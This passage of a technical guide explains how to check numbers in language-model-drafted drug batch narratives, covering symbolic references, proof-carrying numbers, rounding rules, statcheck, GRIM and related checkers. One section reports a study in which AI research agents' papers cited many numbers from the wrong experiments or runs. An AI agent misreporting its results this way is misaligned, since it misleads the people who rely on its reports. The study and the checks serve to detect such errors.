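If the schema has a required "root cause" field, the model must fill it, and for batch 41 it would probably enter lot E-17. The field therefore needs a permitted value such as "not established". A company could also allow any other value only when the source data contain a completed investigation.

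Schemas are most useful when their fields hold identifiers that software can look up. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring formal arguments. A model turns the user's plain-English request into a structured proposal, and software rejects any proposal that refers to an unknown rule. The software then returns the errors to the model for another attempt. After three failed attempts, it abandons the request and reports the problems to the user. A drafting system for regulated records should also stop after repeated failures, because a missing draft is much easier to notice than a bad one.

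### Symbolic references

With symbolic references, the model never writes the value. It writes a pointer to a place in the source data, and ordinary software replaces the pointer with whatever is stored there. The best-known version is SymGen, which Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, introduced. For batch 41, the model would write something like this, with the pointers in curly braces:

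"Batch {b41.number} dissolved {b41.dissolution} %, below the lower control limit of {limits.lower_control} %."

The software looks up the three pointers and produces "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 %." The reader gets the same sentence as before, but the digits come straight from the table, so the model can't mistype 78.6 or replace an unusual value with a more familiar one. Each pointer also identifies where its value came from, so the software can show a reviewer the source of any number on the screen.

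In SymGen's direct form, the model includes pointers as it writes the text. In the indirect form, it first writes ordinary prose and then rewrites it with pointers, which takes roughly twice as much generated text. If a pointer doesn't match anything in the data, SymGen prints "undefined" in its place. If the software can't process the draft at all, it prints a notice that the text is not available. At least one pointer failed in up to 4% of the texts, depending on the model and the task. A company should reject such drafts automatically.

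SymGen's effect on the quality of the text depends on the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared it with ordinary prompting using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. On short biographies of fictional people, GPT-4 with examples in its prompt scored 32.4 with ordinary prompting, 36.8 with direct SymGen and 37.6 with the indirect form. On basketball reports, which draw on much larger tables, the corresponding scores were 9.1, 7.0 and 8.3. Weaker models had more trouble. GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers to 94% of a small set of finance questions under ordinary prompting, but to only 66% when it had to use pointers. BLEU is a crude measure, but these results suggest that pointers do little harm to a capable model's text when the table is as small as the one for batch 41.

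Three of the researchers checked the pointers in 20 basketball reports per model and judged 99.77% of GPT-3.5's and 99.52% of GPT-4's to be correct in context. A simple program that searched the text for values from the table and guessed their origin was right only 35 to 46% of the time, because the same number often occurs in many places.

Even at 99.5 % accuracy, some pointers will be wrong, and a wrong pointer produces a misattributed number. The careful narrative for batch 41 contains seven items that could be pointers: three batch numbers, the result, two limits and the excipient lot. If errors are independent, the measured rates imply that about 1.6 to 3.3 % of such narratives contain at least one wrong pointer. The true rate is probably lower, because basketball tables are far more confusing and current models are better. A wrong pointer is also easier to catch than a wrong digit,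 because software can detect when a sentence about batch 41 contains a pointer to batch 40.

In one test, SymGen had no clear advantage over ordinary prompting, although it should have had one if its pointers stopped the model from falling back on what it had learned. The researchers changed facts about 167 famous scientists and had GPT-3.5 write obituaries from the altered data. Without examples in the prompt, 71.8% of the facts came through correctly with SymGen, compared with 69.1% with ordinary prompting. With examples, the figures were 78.6% for SymGen and 79.3% for ordinary prompting. The measurement may explain part of this result, because the researchers also used GPT-3.5 to extract the facts from the obituaries. SymGen texts also left out slightly more facts, which the researchers describe as favouring "precision at the expense of recall".

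SymGen also allows the model to write ordinary text, including numbers, between the pointers. A company that wants the full guarantee has to add a software check that rejects any digit or number word the model wrote itself.

There seems to be no published rerun of these experiments with 2025 or 2026 models, but the mechanism is still in use. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses placeholders to create artificial German patient notes. Software inserts the names and other personal details, adjusts their grammar (changing "Fehling" to "Fehlings" where needed) and records the exact position of each inserted value, so every such detail can be traced to its origin without a later search.

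### Computing derived numbers beforehand

A pointer can only refer to a value that exists in the data. The figure in "Dissolution fell by 4.5 percentage points" is derived and does not appear in the table, so either the model or code must calculate it.

With SymGen, the model writes the calculation and software does the arithmetic. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 reasoning in words solved 95 % of the original problems, but only 64 % after one number in each was replaced with a large random one. With SymGen, it solved 75 % of the altered problems. The software did the sums correctly, but many of the remaining errors came from formulas that looked sensible but were wrong. For the tablet, a model could subtract batch 41's result from batch 39's instead of from batch 38's. The software would do that subtraction correctly, but the answer would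 be wrong.

It is safer for a person to write the formulas once and for code to supply the results as named facts before the model starts:

| Named fact | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from batch 38 to batch 41 | 4.5 percentage points | 83.1 − 78.6 |
| Distance below the control limit | 0.9 percentage points | 79.5 − 78.6 |
| Position relative to the control limit | below | 78.6 < 79.5 |
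| Margin above the specification | 3.6 percentage points | 78.6 − 75 |
| Distance from the mean | −3.6 standard deviations | (78.6 − 84.0) / 1.5 |
| Status of the cause | not established | no completed investigation in the data |

Using code helps mainly because the model no longer has to choose the rows and decide what to do with them. A current model would rarely get the subtraction itself wrong, such as 83.1 minus 78.6. In Wang and Liu's terms, code turns a question of the hardest type, where GPT-5.4-Mini was right 77 % of the time on real facts, into one of the easiest type, where it was right every time.

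Names also distinguish equal numbers. The two values of 3.6 in the table have different names, units and pointers, so a mix-up between them is visible. The list can include words too. If "below" is a named fact, software can insert it like a number, and the model doesn't have to work out the comparison.

The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance which facts are worth computing. A wrong formula will also produce the same error in every narrative until someone notices. But a company can test a formula thoroughly once, which is not possible for calculations that a model makes afresh each time.

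### Fixed templates

A fixed template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Batch {number} dissolved {result} %, {position} the lower control limit of {limit} %." Software fills in every gap, including the position word, such as "above". The model at most chooses between approved wordings or orders the sentences. This method predates language models by decades. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues accept that well-made templates can guarantee that nothing is invented, but say they take a lot of manual work, suit only one field and may sound robotic.

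For batch records, the serious drawback of rule-based text is the manual work of writing the rules, not the robotic style. Language models can reduce that work. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a model write a Python program that turns data into text by fixed rules. The model writes only the program, not the individual texts. On a standard test set, the program's texts scored higher on automatic quality measures than texts the same model wrote directly. They also contained fewer invented details than texts from an older neural model trained for the task. The advantage for a drug maker is that people can read and test such a program before anyone uses it.

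Templates fail when something happens that nobody planned for. If the laboratory repaired its dissolution instrument between batches 40 and 41 and no template mentions repairs, the narrative will leave out what may be the most important fact. The order of sentences can also mislead. A company might well approve both "Batch 39 was the first to contain lot E-17" and "Dissolution has fallen since", and both are true, but together they suggest that the lot caused the fall.

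### Correct numbers in false sentences

The model still writes the words around the values in every method except fully fixed templates. For example, it could write "Excipient lot {b39.new_lot} lowered the dissolution of batch {b41.number} to {b41.dissolution} %." All three pointers are right and the software will insert the right values, but the sentence claims a cause that nobody has established. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit of SymGen, which guarantees where a value came from but doesn't control how the sentence uses it.

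A closed input also leaves out information needed to find the cause. The batch 41 table doesn't include the tablet press's maintenance log, the instrument's calibration record or results for other products made with lot E-17, all of which an experienced chemist would ask for. A confined model can only restate the table, and a critic could fairly say that this explains little, since anyone can see from the chart that dissolution fell.

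Confining a model to its data can produce a thin narrative, but in a regulated record that is better than an invented cause. Readers of a thin narrative can see that the question is still open. If the model invents a cause, the question appears settled, and the company may quarantine an excipient that isn't at fault while a faulty instrument goes on producing wrong results.

A company can still use the model's general knowledge by running two separate tasks. In the first, an unconfined model suggests possible causes and checks to the investigator, and these suggestions stay out of the narrative. In the second, a confined model drafts the narrative. If the investigator checks the instrument and finds it in order, for example, that finding becomes part of the source data, and the next draft can include it.

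### Telling the model to say that the cause is unknown

A prompt that only forbids unsupported causes gives the model nothing to write where readers expect an explanation, and a model trained on finished investigation reports is likely to supply a cause anyway. A better prompt specifies what to write instead: "If the source data contain no completed investigation, write that the data do not establish a cause. Do not name a likely cause." Without the last instruction, a model could write that the data do not establish a cause and then add that lot E-17 is the probable explanation.

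None of the experiments above tested an instruction of this kind, so there is no good estimate of how often models would follow it. The results on instructions in general suggest that it would help but not always work. Software can do this more reliably. If the status of the cause is a named fact, a template can insert "The data do not establish the cause" whenever the status is "not established", regardless of what the model writes. The model could still contradict that sentence elsewhere in the draft, so a reviewer still has to look for causal claims.

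"No cause was found" implies that someone looked for one, which may not have happened by the time of the first draft. "The data do not establish the cause" is accurate on the day of the alarm. It should be followed by the next step and the name of the person responsible for it, or readers could take the question as closed.

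## How does a rule compare the numbers in a text with the source?

Wherever the model writes digits itself, something has to compare them with the source data, and ordinary software can do most of that work. Suppose the model drafts this sentence:

"Dissolution in batch 41 fell to 78.6 %, 3.6 standard deviations below the mean of 84.0 %, a drop of 5.4 percentage points."

The sentence contains five numbers. Two of them, 78.6 and 84.0, appear in the source data. Another two, 3.6 and 5.4, are derived, and 41 is a name rather than a quantity. All five are correct, and a good numeric check should confirm that.

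### The procedure

A complete check has eight steps:

1. The software finds every number in the text. A search for digits is enough here, but it would miss "the last four batches", "half" and "doubled", so the software also needs a list of number words.
2. It sets aside identifiers and dates and compares them with lists of their own. Otherwise it might read lot E-17 as minus 17.
3. It puts the remaining numbers into a common form. "3.6 below the mean" becomes −3.6, 250 mg becomes 0.25 g, and "1.2 million" becomes 1,200,000. Percentages and percentage points stay separate.
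4. It links each number to an item in the source data, such as 78.6 to the dissolution of batch 41.
5. It recomputes each derived number from source values, using a fixed formula.
6. It compares the number in the text with the stored or recomputed value, within a tolerance for rounding.
7. It returns a verdict for each number: matched, mismatched or unverified.
8. It fails closed, which means that it treats whatever it has not verified as unverified, never as correct. A number without a link or a formula goes to a person, and so does the whole draft if the software crashes.

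For the example sentence, the result looks like this:

| Number in the text | Linked to | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | List of batch numbers | None | Matched |
| 78.6 % | Dissolution of batch 41 | None | Matched |
| 3.6 standard deviations below | Distance of batch 41 from the mean | (78.6 − 84.0) / 1.5 = −3.6 | Matched |
| 84.0 % | Historical mean | None | Matched |
| 5.4 percentage points | Fall from the mean to batch 41 | 84.0 − 78.6 = 5.4 | Matched |

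The hardest step is linking a number in the text to the source value or calculation it refers to. The weakest kind of numeric check, a presence check, skips this step and only establishes whether the number occurs somewhere in the source data. Trying every possible calculation doesn't establish the link either, because different calculations can give the same number. The source data contain eight percentages (four results, the mean, two control limits and the specification minimum), which have 28 differences between them. Two of these are 5.4, because batch 38 happens to lie 5.4 percentage points below the upper control limit, and four are 4.5. The systems described below differ mainly in how they make the link.

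Ordinary computer arithmetic gives 5.400000000000006 for 84.0 − 78.6, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A check that requires exact equality would reject the correct 5.4. Programmers can avoid this by using decimal arithmetic or by rounding the result before comparing.

### Percent and percentage points

If the draft had called the fall from the mean "a 5.4 % drop", it would have been wrong. A percentage drop is relative to the starting value, and 5.4 / 84.0 is 6.4 %. The mistake is easy to make because dissolution is itself a percentage. Software can easily miss it too if step 3 discards the units, because the 5.4 in the text then matches the 5.4 from the formula.

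The starting value matters as much as the unit:

| Fall to batch 41 from | In percentage points | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| The historical mean, 84.0 % | 5.4 | 6.4 % |
| Batch 38, 83.1 % | 4.5 | 5.4 % |
| Batch 40, 80.7 % | 2.1 | 2.6 % |

So "a 5.4 % drop" is false for the mean and true for batch 38. Software that tried every starting value until one fitted would pass the false claim about the mean. It is safer to take the starting value from the sentence, and to leave the number unverified if the sentence doesn't name one. A company could also make its narratives easier to check by always giving changes in percentage points.

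### Proof-Carrying Numbers

The most direct way to link a number to its source is to make the model label the number as it writes. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a protocol for this. It starts with a claim record for each value in the source data. For the dissolution of batch 41, the record would hold these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | d41 |
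| Indicator | Dissolution |
| Entity | Batch 41 |
| Time | Date of the test |
| Value | 78.6 |
| Unit | % |
| Metadata | Version of the data set |

The model then wraps each number in a token that names a record. In simplified notation, it writes "Batch 41 dissolved {d41: 78.6} %." This resembles the symbolic references of SymGen, except that there the software inserts the digits, whereas here the model writes them and the software checks them. The software looks up d41, converts both values to the same unit and compares them under one or more of four policies:

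| Policy | The number passes if | Example for a source value of 78.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both values are equal | 78.6 |
| Rounded | Both values, rounded to a set number of decimals, are equal | 79, if the policy rounds to whole numbers |
| Alias | Both values are equal after an approved change of scale | 0.786, with an approved factor of 100 |
| Tolerance with qualifier | The value lies within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 78", with a margin of 1 |

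A company can allow several policies at once, and a number passes if it satisfies any of them. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

The software that displays the text makes the comparison and marks each number "verified" if it passes, "bare" if it has no token, or "flagged" if it fails. Only verified numbers get a mark of approval. A model can't add that mark by writing "verified" or a tick after a number, because the display software assigns the marks.

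Solatorio gives short proofs of several properties:

- Every number marked as verified matches some claim record under the policy in force.
- Every number with a valid token that satisfies the policy gets the mark.
- Every number with no token, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison stays unverified.
- A stricter policy never verifies a number that a looser one would reject.
- Symbols or words in the model's text can't change a number's status.

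He also shows that the time needed grows only in proportion to the count of numbers. If the data provider signs its records cryptographically, a tampered record can pass only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the related methods.

Most of these proofs take a sentence or two, because the properties follow almost directly from how the checking software works. They are still useful because they define exactly what a mark means. They assume that the software has no bugs, and they cover only whether a number matches a record, so a sentence about batch 41 with a correct token for batch 40 would still pass.

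The proofs also don't cover how often models attach the tokens. Solatorio mentions "early experiments" in which prompting or light retraining led models to do so with reasonable reliability, but gives no figures and calls for more testing. The rate matters because every number without a token goes to a reviewer. The paper demonstrates one complete run, in which a model looked up economic growth in the Philippines, received 5.69201612823412 % and wrote 5.69 %. The software flagged this sensible rounding because the demonstration used the exact policy.

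The published protocol also can't verify derived numbers, a gap Solatorio leaves to future work. In the example sentence, it can verify 78.6 and 84.0 but not 3.6 or 5.4. A company can close much of this gap by computing derived numbers beforehand and giving each its own claim record. The list of named facts for batch 41 already includes the −3.6 standard deviations but not the 5.4 percentage points, so the 5.4 would stay unverified until somebody added it.

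### How much rounding should pass?

The protocol's rounding policy is flawed because it rounds both the number in the text and the source value before comparing them. If the policy rounds to whole numbers, a displayed 79.4 and a source value of 78.6 both become 79, so the software marks 79.4 as verified even though the two values are 0.8 apart. A displayed 78.4 is only 0.2 away from the source, but it fails because it becomes 78. A false match can also happen in Solatorio's own example, in which the source value is 5.7% growth and the policy allows whole numbers. A displayed 6 passes, as intended, but so would 6.4.

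A better rule is that the source value must lie within half a unit of the last digit shown. If the text shows a number with *k* decimals, the number passes when

|source − shown| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−*k*)

Writing "79" implies a range of 78.5 to 79.5, which includes 78.6, but writing "79.4" implies 79.35 to 79.45, which excludes it.

| Shown in the text (source: 78.6) | Exact equality | Both sides rounded to whole numbers | Half a unit of the last digit |
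|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 79 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 79.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 79.4 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 78.4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

As the rows for 79 and 79.0 show, the software must read the number as text first. Converting "79.0" to a numerical value drops the zero, which shows that the writer claimed to know the first decimal.

The protocol needs only a small change, which is for the software to take the number of decimals from the text instead of the policy. Rounding the displayed number then changes nothing, and the two rules agree unless the source lies exactly halfway between two possible roundings. For example, if the source is 78.65, the half-unit rule accepts both 78.6 and 78.7, while the other rule accepts only one.

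The repair also avoids a complication with the proof about stricter and looser policies, which holds only if the looser policy accepts everything the stricter one accepts. Rounding to whole numbers can reject a pair that rounding to one decimal accepts, even though it seems looser. For example, a displayed 78.46 and a source value of 78.54 both round to 78.5, but as whole numbers they become 78 and 79. A company that switched from one decimal to whole numbers could therefore see a verified number lose its mark, although Solatorio describes that as impossible when a policy is relaxed.

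The half-unit rule can still allow a confusing sentence when a result is close to a limit. Suppose a batch dissolves 79.46 % and the control limit is 79.5 %. The result correctly rounds to 79.5 %, so the narrative could read "the result of 79.5 % is below the control limit of 79.5 %", which appears to contradict itself. The software should compare the unrounded result with the limit, and require an extra decimal in the text whenever rounding hides the difference.

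### Checking a text against itself: statcheck and GRIM

Numeric checks are older than today's language models. One of the best-tested is statcheck, a program for psychology papers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used it on more than 250,000 results in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. Psychologists commonly report a statistical test as three numbers: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the amount of data) and a p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect). The p-value follows from the other two numbers, so a program can recompute it without the data.

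Statcheck converts the paper to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It handles rounding by applying the half-unit rule to the inputs. For example, a paper might report *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05. A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which is inconsistent with the printed *p* < .05. But the printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, so the p-value could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613. Since part of that range is below .05, statcheck doesn't flag the result.

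*Statistical heartburn*, a re-analysis of four articles about pizza from one laboratory, used the same idea to put upper and lower bounds on recomputed test statistics. Rounding affects the check on batch 41 too. If the software has only the rounded values 78.6, 84.0 and 1.5, the true distance from the mean could be as small as 5.3 / 1.55 = 3.42 standard deviations or as large as 5.5 / 1.45 = 3.79. A check that allowed for this would have to pass anything from 3.4 to 3.8. Storing the unrounded values takes little effort and lets the software calculate the distance precisely and reject every figure except the correct one.

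Nuijten and colleagues found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the 16,695 papers whose results statcheck could read. In one in eight papers, an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Human authors also get derived numbers wrong, even in peer-reviewed papers.

Statcheck's weakness is that it misses many results. In a comparison with 1,148 results that people had extracted by hand, it found 67.5 %. It mostly missed results in tables and results with an extra number in the middle. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes another comparison, in which statcheck extracted 648 of 1,120 results, or 57.9 %. These gaps are harmless if the user knows about them, but a report of no errors can be mistaken for evidence that the numbers are correct. Statcheck found no errors in the pizza articles,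 but *Statistical heartburn* explains that it had been unable to identify most of the test statistics. A check for regulated records should therefore report how many numbers it did not verify, along with how many it matched.

The numbers in a text can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, *Evaluation of JATSdecoder* reports that Nuijten and colleagues screened 39,717 articles and found checkable results in 16,695 of them, or 42 %. The original paper gives 30,717 articles and 54.4 %. Somebody apparently miscopied one digit of the total, and 42 % is the correct percentage for that wrong total. A rule can therefore find the error only by comparing the text with the source, not by recomputing the percentage from the two numbers in the text.

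GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, also needs only the text. It works because an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible. *The GRIM Test* reports that the test was applicable to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles, and that 36 of the 71 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

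GRIM can't check the dissolution results for batch 41 because dissolution is a continuous measurement, but it would work for counts. If an inspector examines 25 packs, the average number of defects per pack can't be 0.30, because seven defects give 0.28 and eight give 0.32. The test rules out fewer averages as the sample grows, and with 100 packs or more, every average with two decimals is possible.

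### AggChecker: guessing the link

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a tool for checking texts that carry no tokens. AggChecker takes an article and the database behind it, turns each numerical statement into a query, runs it and compares the result with the number in the text. One news article about suspensions in American football mentioned four lifetime bans, three of them for repeated substance abuse. To check the second number, AggChecker had to identify the right query, which was a count of the rows with an indefinite ban for repeated substance abuse. The correct count was four, not three.

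The article's author agreed that the text was out of date because the data had changed after publication. The same could easily happen to a batch record if a laboratory corrected a result after the narrative was finished. The company should therefore store the exact version of the source data that the software used, and run the check again whenever the data or the text changes. This includes changes made by the reviewer, who can also mistype a number.

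AggChecker guesses which query is right from three clues: the words around the number, the kinds of query that fit other statements in the same article, and whether a query's result equals the number in the text. The last clue works because most published numbers are right. The test data allowed an average of 38 billion possible queries, and the query AggChecker ranked as most likely was correct for 58.4% of statements. It can flag a wrong number without finding the right query, as long as none of the likely queries gives that number.

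Jo and colleagues designed AggChecker to assist people. In a study with eight users, participants verified statements about six times as fast with it as they did by writing queries themselves, and they usually found the right query among the tool's first five suggestions.

Guessing is the wrong approach for a drug maker whose own model writes the draft, because the model can supply tokens. A tool like AggChecker is more useful for narratives that people wrote, but its rounding rule would have to change. It allows rounding to any number of significant digits, and 78.6 rounded to one digit is 80. "Batch 41 dissolved 80 %" would therefore pass, even though 80 % is above the lower control limit and the real result, 78.6 %, is below it.

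### Two models extract, fixed code calculates

A newer design uses language models for reading and leaves the arithmetic to fixed code. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe it as part of SKEPTHICAL, a system that looks for errors in scientific papers. The numerical part works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 read the paper separately and list the numerical statements to check. For each, they choose one of eleven kinds of check, copy the number exactly as printed and quote at least eight consecutive words around it.
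2. A Python program keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same quotation, number and kind of check. It puts the rest on a list of unverified items.
3. GPT-4.1 sees the quotation and the kind of check, but not the number that the other two models reported, and reads the number from the quotation. The program accepts the statement only if all three agree.
4. A fixed function for that kind of check does the calculation and compares the result with the printed number.

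The eleven kinds cover agreement between the abstract and the body of the paper, table row totals, table column totals, percentages that should add up to 100, percentages of a stated quantity, ratios, differences, whole numbers that should be equal, constants that appear more than once, rounded values, and sums that should equal a stated total. The "difference" function could check the 5.4 percentage points in the batch 41 sentence. The 3.6 standard deviations need a subtraction followed by a division, so a company would probably write a twelfth function for them.

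Requiring two extractors to agree protects against a model that misreads or invents a number, but it reduces coverage. If each extractor found 90% of the statements and their omissions were unrelated, both would find only 81%. SKEPTHICAL sends the paper to GPT-5.5 once more to look for errors that the earlier steps missed, and labels what GPT-5.5 finds as not mechanically verified.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested the whole system by planting errors in 30 recent papers. It detected 80.0 % of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers and 91.1 % in machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 on its own did about as well, detecting 79.5 % and 91.1 % with detailed instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 detected 80.0 % in both fields.

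When code checks the numbers, a person can inspect the calculation. If the code flags 84.0 − 78.6 = 4.5 as wrong, anyone can confirm the error and run the check again next year, whereas a model's unexplained verdict may change from one run to the next. This matters more for a regulated record than for a referee report. The advantage applies only to the parts that ran as code, and the published detection rates also include errors that a model found by reading.

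Like statcheck, the numerical part of SKEPTHICAL checks a paper's numbers against other parts of the same paper. To use it for batch 41, a company would have to link it to the source data. For a four-sentence narrative, tokens provide that link much more simply.

### False alarms and misses

Every numeric check flags some correct numbers and passes some wrong ones. The published results for AggChecker show how closely these two errors are connected. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 392 statements, of which 48 were wrong and 344 were correct. The counts below are calculated from those percentages and are approximate.

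| Clues that AggChecker used | Wrong statements flagged, of 48 | Correct statements flagged, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Words around the number | 45 | 293 |
| Also whether the query's result equals the number | 34 | 70 |
| Also the kinds of query in the rest of the article | 34 | 60 |

When the tool used only the words, it caught nearly every error but also flagged most of the correct statements, so it was hardly more useful than rereading the article. When it also favored queries that matched the text, it raised over 200 fewer false alarms but missed 11 more errors. Jo and colleagues could also adjust this tradeoff with a single setting, the assumed probability that a statement is true. With a lower value, the tool caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

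The choice of tolerance has a similar effect. If the software requires exact equality, it flags the harmless 5.69 from the Philippines, but a wide margin can let through a number on the wrong side of a control limit. The half-unit rule is a good compromise because its strictness depends on how precisely the writer stated the number.

Many false alarms would remain even with a wider tolerance. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* attributes some of statcheck's false alarms to corrections for multiple testing, which legitimately raise p-values but which the program doesn't account for. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists two more possible causes: one-tailed tests that the program treats as two-tailed, and commas that authors use as decimal points. In a batch narrative, likely causes are "one" as a pronoun, the number of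 a regulation, and the "three" in "three standard deviations". To prevent these false alarms, somebody has to add the missing rule or value and test the change on old narratives before using it.

When errors are rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that statcheck catches more than 83 % of errors and correctly passes more than 96 % of consistent results. Suppose a company's check had exactly those rates, and 10 of every 1,000 numbers in its drafts were wrong. The check would flag about 8 of the 10 errors and about 40 correct numbers, so five in six flags would be false. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that flagged nothing would be 99 % accurate.

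That many false alarms would be tolerable for batch narratives. A site that writes 200 narratives a year with five numbers in each would see about 40 false alarms, or less than one a week. A reviewer would spend perhaps a minute on each, while a wrong number in the record could mislead an inspector years later. It makes sense for such a site to choose the stricter setting when in doubt. A company that checks thousands of numbers a day would have more reason to worry that its reviewers will start dismissing flags without reading them.

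## Which errors pass a numeric check?

### Chance matches

A presence check passes a wrong number whenever the source data happen to contain the same digits. In a large table that happens often. Suppose the source data for the tablet covered the last 60 batches instead of four. The control limits are nine percentage points apart, so a result with one decimal has about 90 possible values between them. If 60 results fall evenly at random over those 90 values, the probability that a particular value occurs at least once is

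1 − (89/90)^60 ≈ 0.49

A presence check would therefore pass a random wrong value about half the time. Real results and plausible wrong values both cluster around the mean, which makes matches more likely. If both follow the tablet's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the pass rate rises to about 64%. If the narrative rounds to whole percentages, only about nine values are possible, and the results from 60 batches will almost certainly include any given one.

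The four-batch table has too few numbers for many coincidental matches. The greater danger is a number from the wrong row, as in "Batch 39 gave 80.7 %." Batch 39 gave 81.9 %, and 80.7 % is batch 40's result. A presence check will pass this sentence because 80.7 is in the data. Batch 39 was the first with excipient lot E-17, and the error doubles the apparent drop from batch 38, from 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, so the lot looks more suspicious than it should.

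### Numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how common such errors are in research papers written by AI agents, which are language models that run code and handle files on their own. Nine agents had each attempted fifteen open research problems from a public benchmark, and a language model used as a judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. The benchmark's developers had released the agents' working files, so the researchers could look up where each number came from.

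One researcher labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions. A second labelled 48 of them independently, and the two agreed on 94%.

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
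| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but referred to something else. Correcting for how the researchers chose their sample lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited the new method with the competing method's score of 0.9992. A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The six numbers with no source in the files were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and others looked like calculations the agent had never saved.

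A presence check, which looks for a matching number anywhere in the files, accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The researchers also shifted real values slightly to create numbers that were certainly wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those still matched a number in the files. The files contained so many numbers that a match was very weak evidence that a number was supported.

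### Context scores and decoys

The researchers' own checker starts with the same search for a matching value, using the half-unit rounding rule, and then adds two tests. The first is a context score. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to the matching number in the file, such as a column header or the name of a field:

score = words in common / (√(words in either) × √(words around the claim))

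The score runs from 0 to 1, and a claim must score at least 0.12. Dividing by the number of words in either context lowers the score for long, general labels that share words with almost everything.

The second test uses decoys, which are slightly altered copies of the number. For a claim of 0.4583, the checker repeats the search with ten values between 0.4573 and 0.4593. It certifies the claim only if 0.4583 scores higher than every decoy. If a neighbouring value scores just as high, the original match may be a coincidence.

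The table shows what each test contributes on the 211 labelled claims that were real claims.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of all traceable claims found | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 100% | 87% |
| Context score, no decoys | 103 | 95 | 60% | 19% |
| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 49% | 1.3% |

The context score accounts for nearly all of the reduction in misattribution. The decoys do not improve accuracy on the labelled claims, but they stop almost all coincidental matches. With both tests, 78 of 85 certified claims were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84 to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before anyone labelled a claim, so they could not have tuned the checker to these labels. However, both annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

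However, the checker certified only about 23% of claims in the papers as a whole. It often failed to certify correct numbers in sentences that reported several, because the words describing the other numbers lowered the score. Such sentences are common in narratives about control charts.

### A model as the verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the claims. For each claim, it received the annotators' written guide, the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the files. It recognized 95% of the traceable claims, about twice as many as the fixed rules did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, compared with seven for the rules, and all 19 were numbers from the wrong source.

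The rules and the model work well together. Of the 129 claims not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the model accepted a claim that the rules had not certified, it was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide what a reviewer should read first, but not to replace the reviewer for a regulated record.

### From research papers to four batches

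The four-in-five figure should not be applied to batch narratives, because the agents had thousands of stored results to confuse, while the model drafting the batch 41 narrative has about ten, each clearly labelled. That model may well make fewer errors of this kind, and a larger share of its wrong numbers may come from faulty subtraction. The presence check has the same weakness in batch narratives, as the 80.7 % example shows.

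The context score and the decoys transfer less well than one might expect, because they can pass a number attributed to the wrong batch. For example, "Dissolution of batch 39 was 80.7 %" is false because the table gives that value for batch 40. The words around the number are "dissolution", "batch" and "39", and the table's entry for 80.7 has "dissolution", "batch" and "40". Two words occur in both and four occur in either, so the score is 2 / (√4 × √3) = 0.58, far above the threshold of 0.12. The ten decoys run from 79.7 to 81.7 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 80.7 itself, and none of them occurs in the table, so the checker would certify the false sentence.

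In a table of 60 batches, the false claim probably would not beat all ten decoys, because at least one of them would almost certainly occur there under a label just as similar as batch 40's. A method built for large, messy files can therefore fail on a small, tidy table where the labels differ only in one number.

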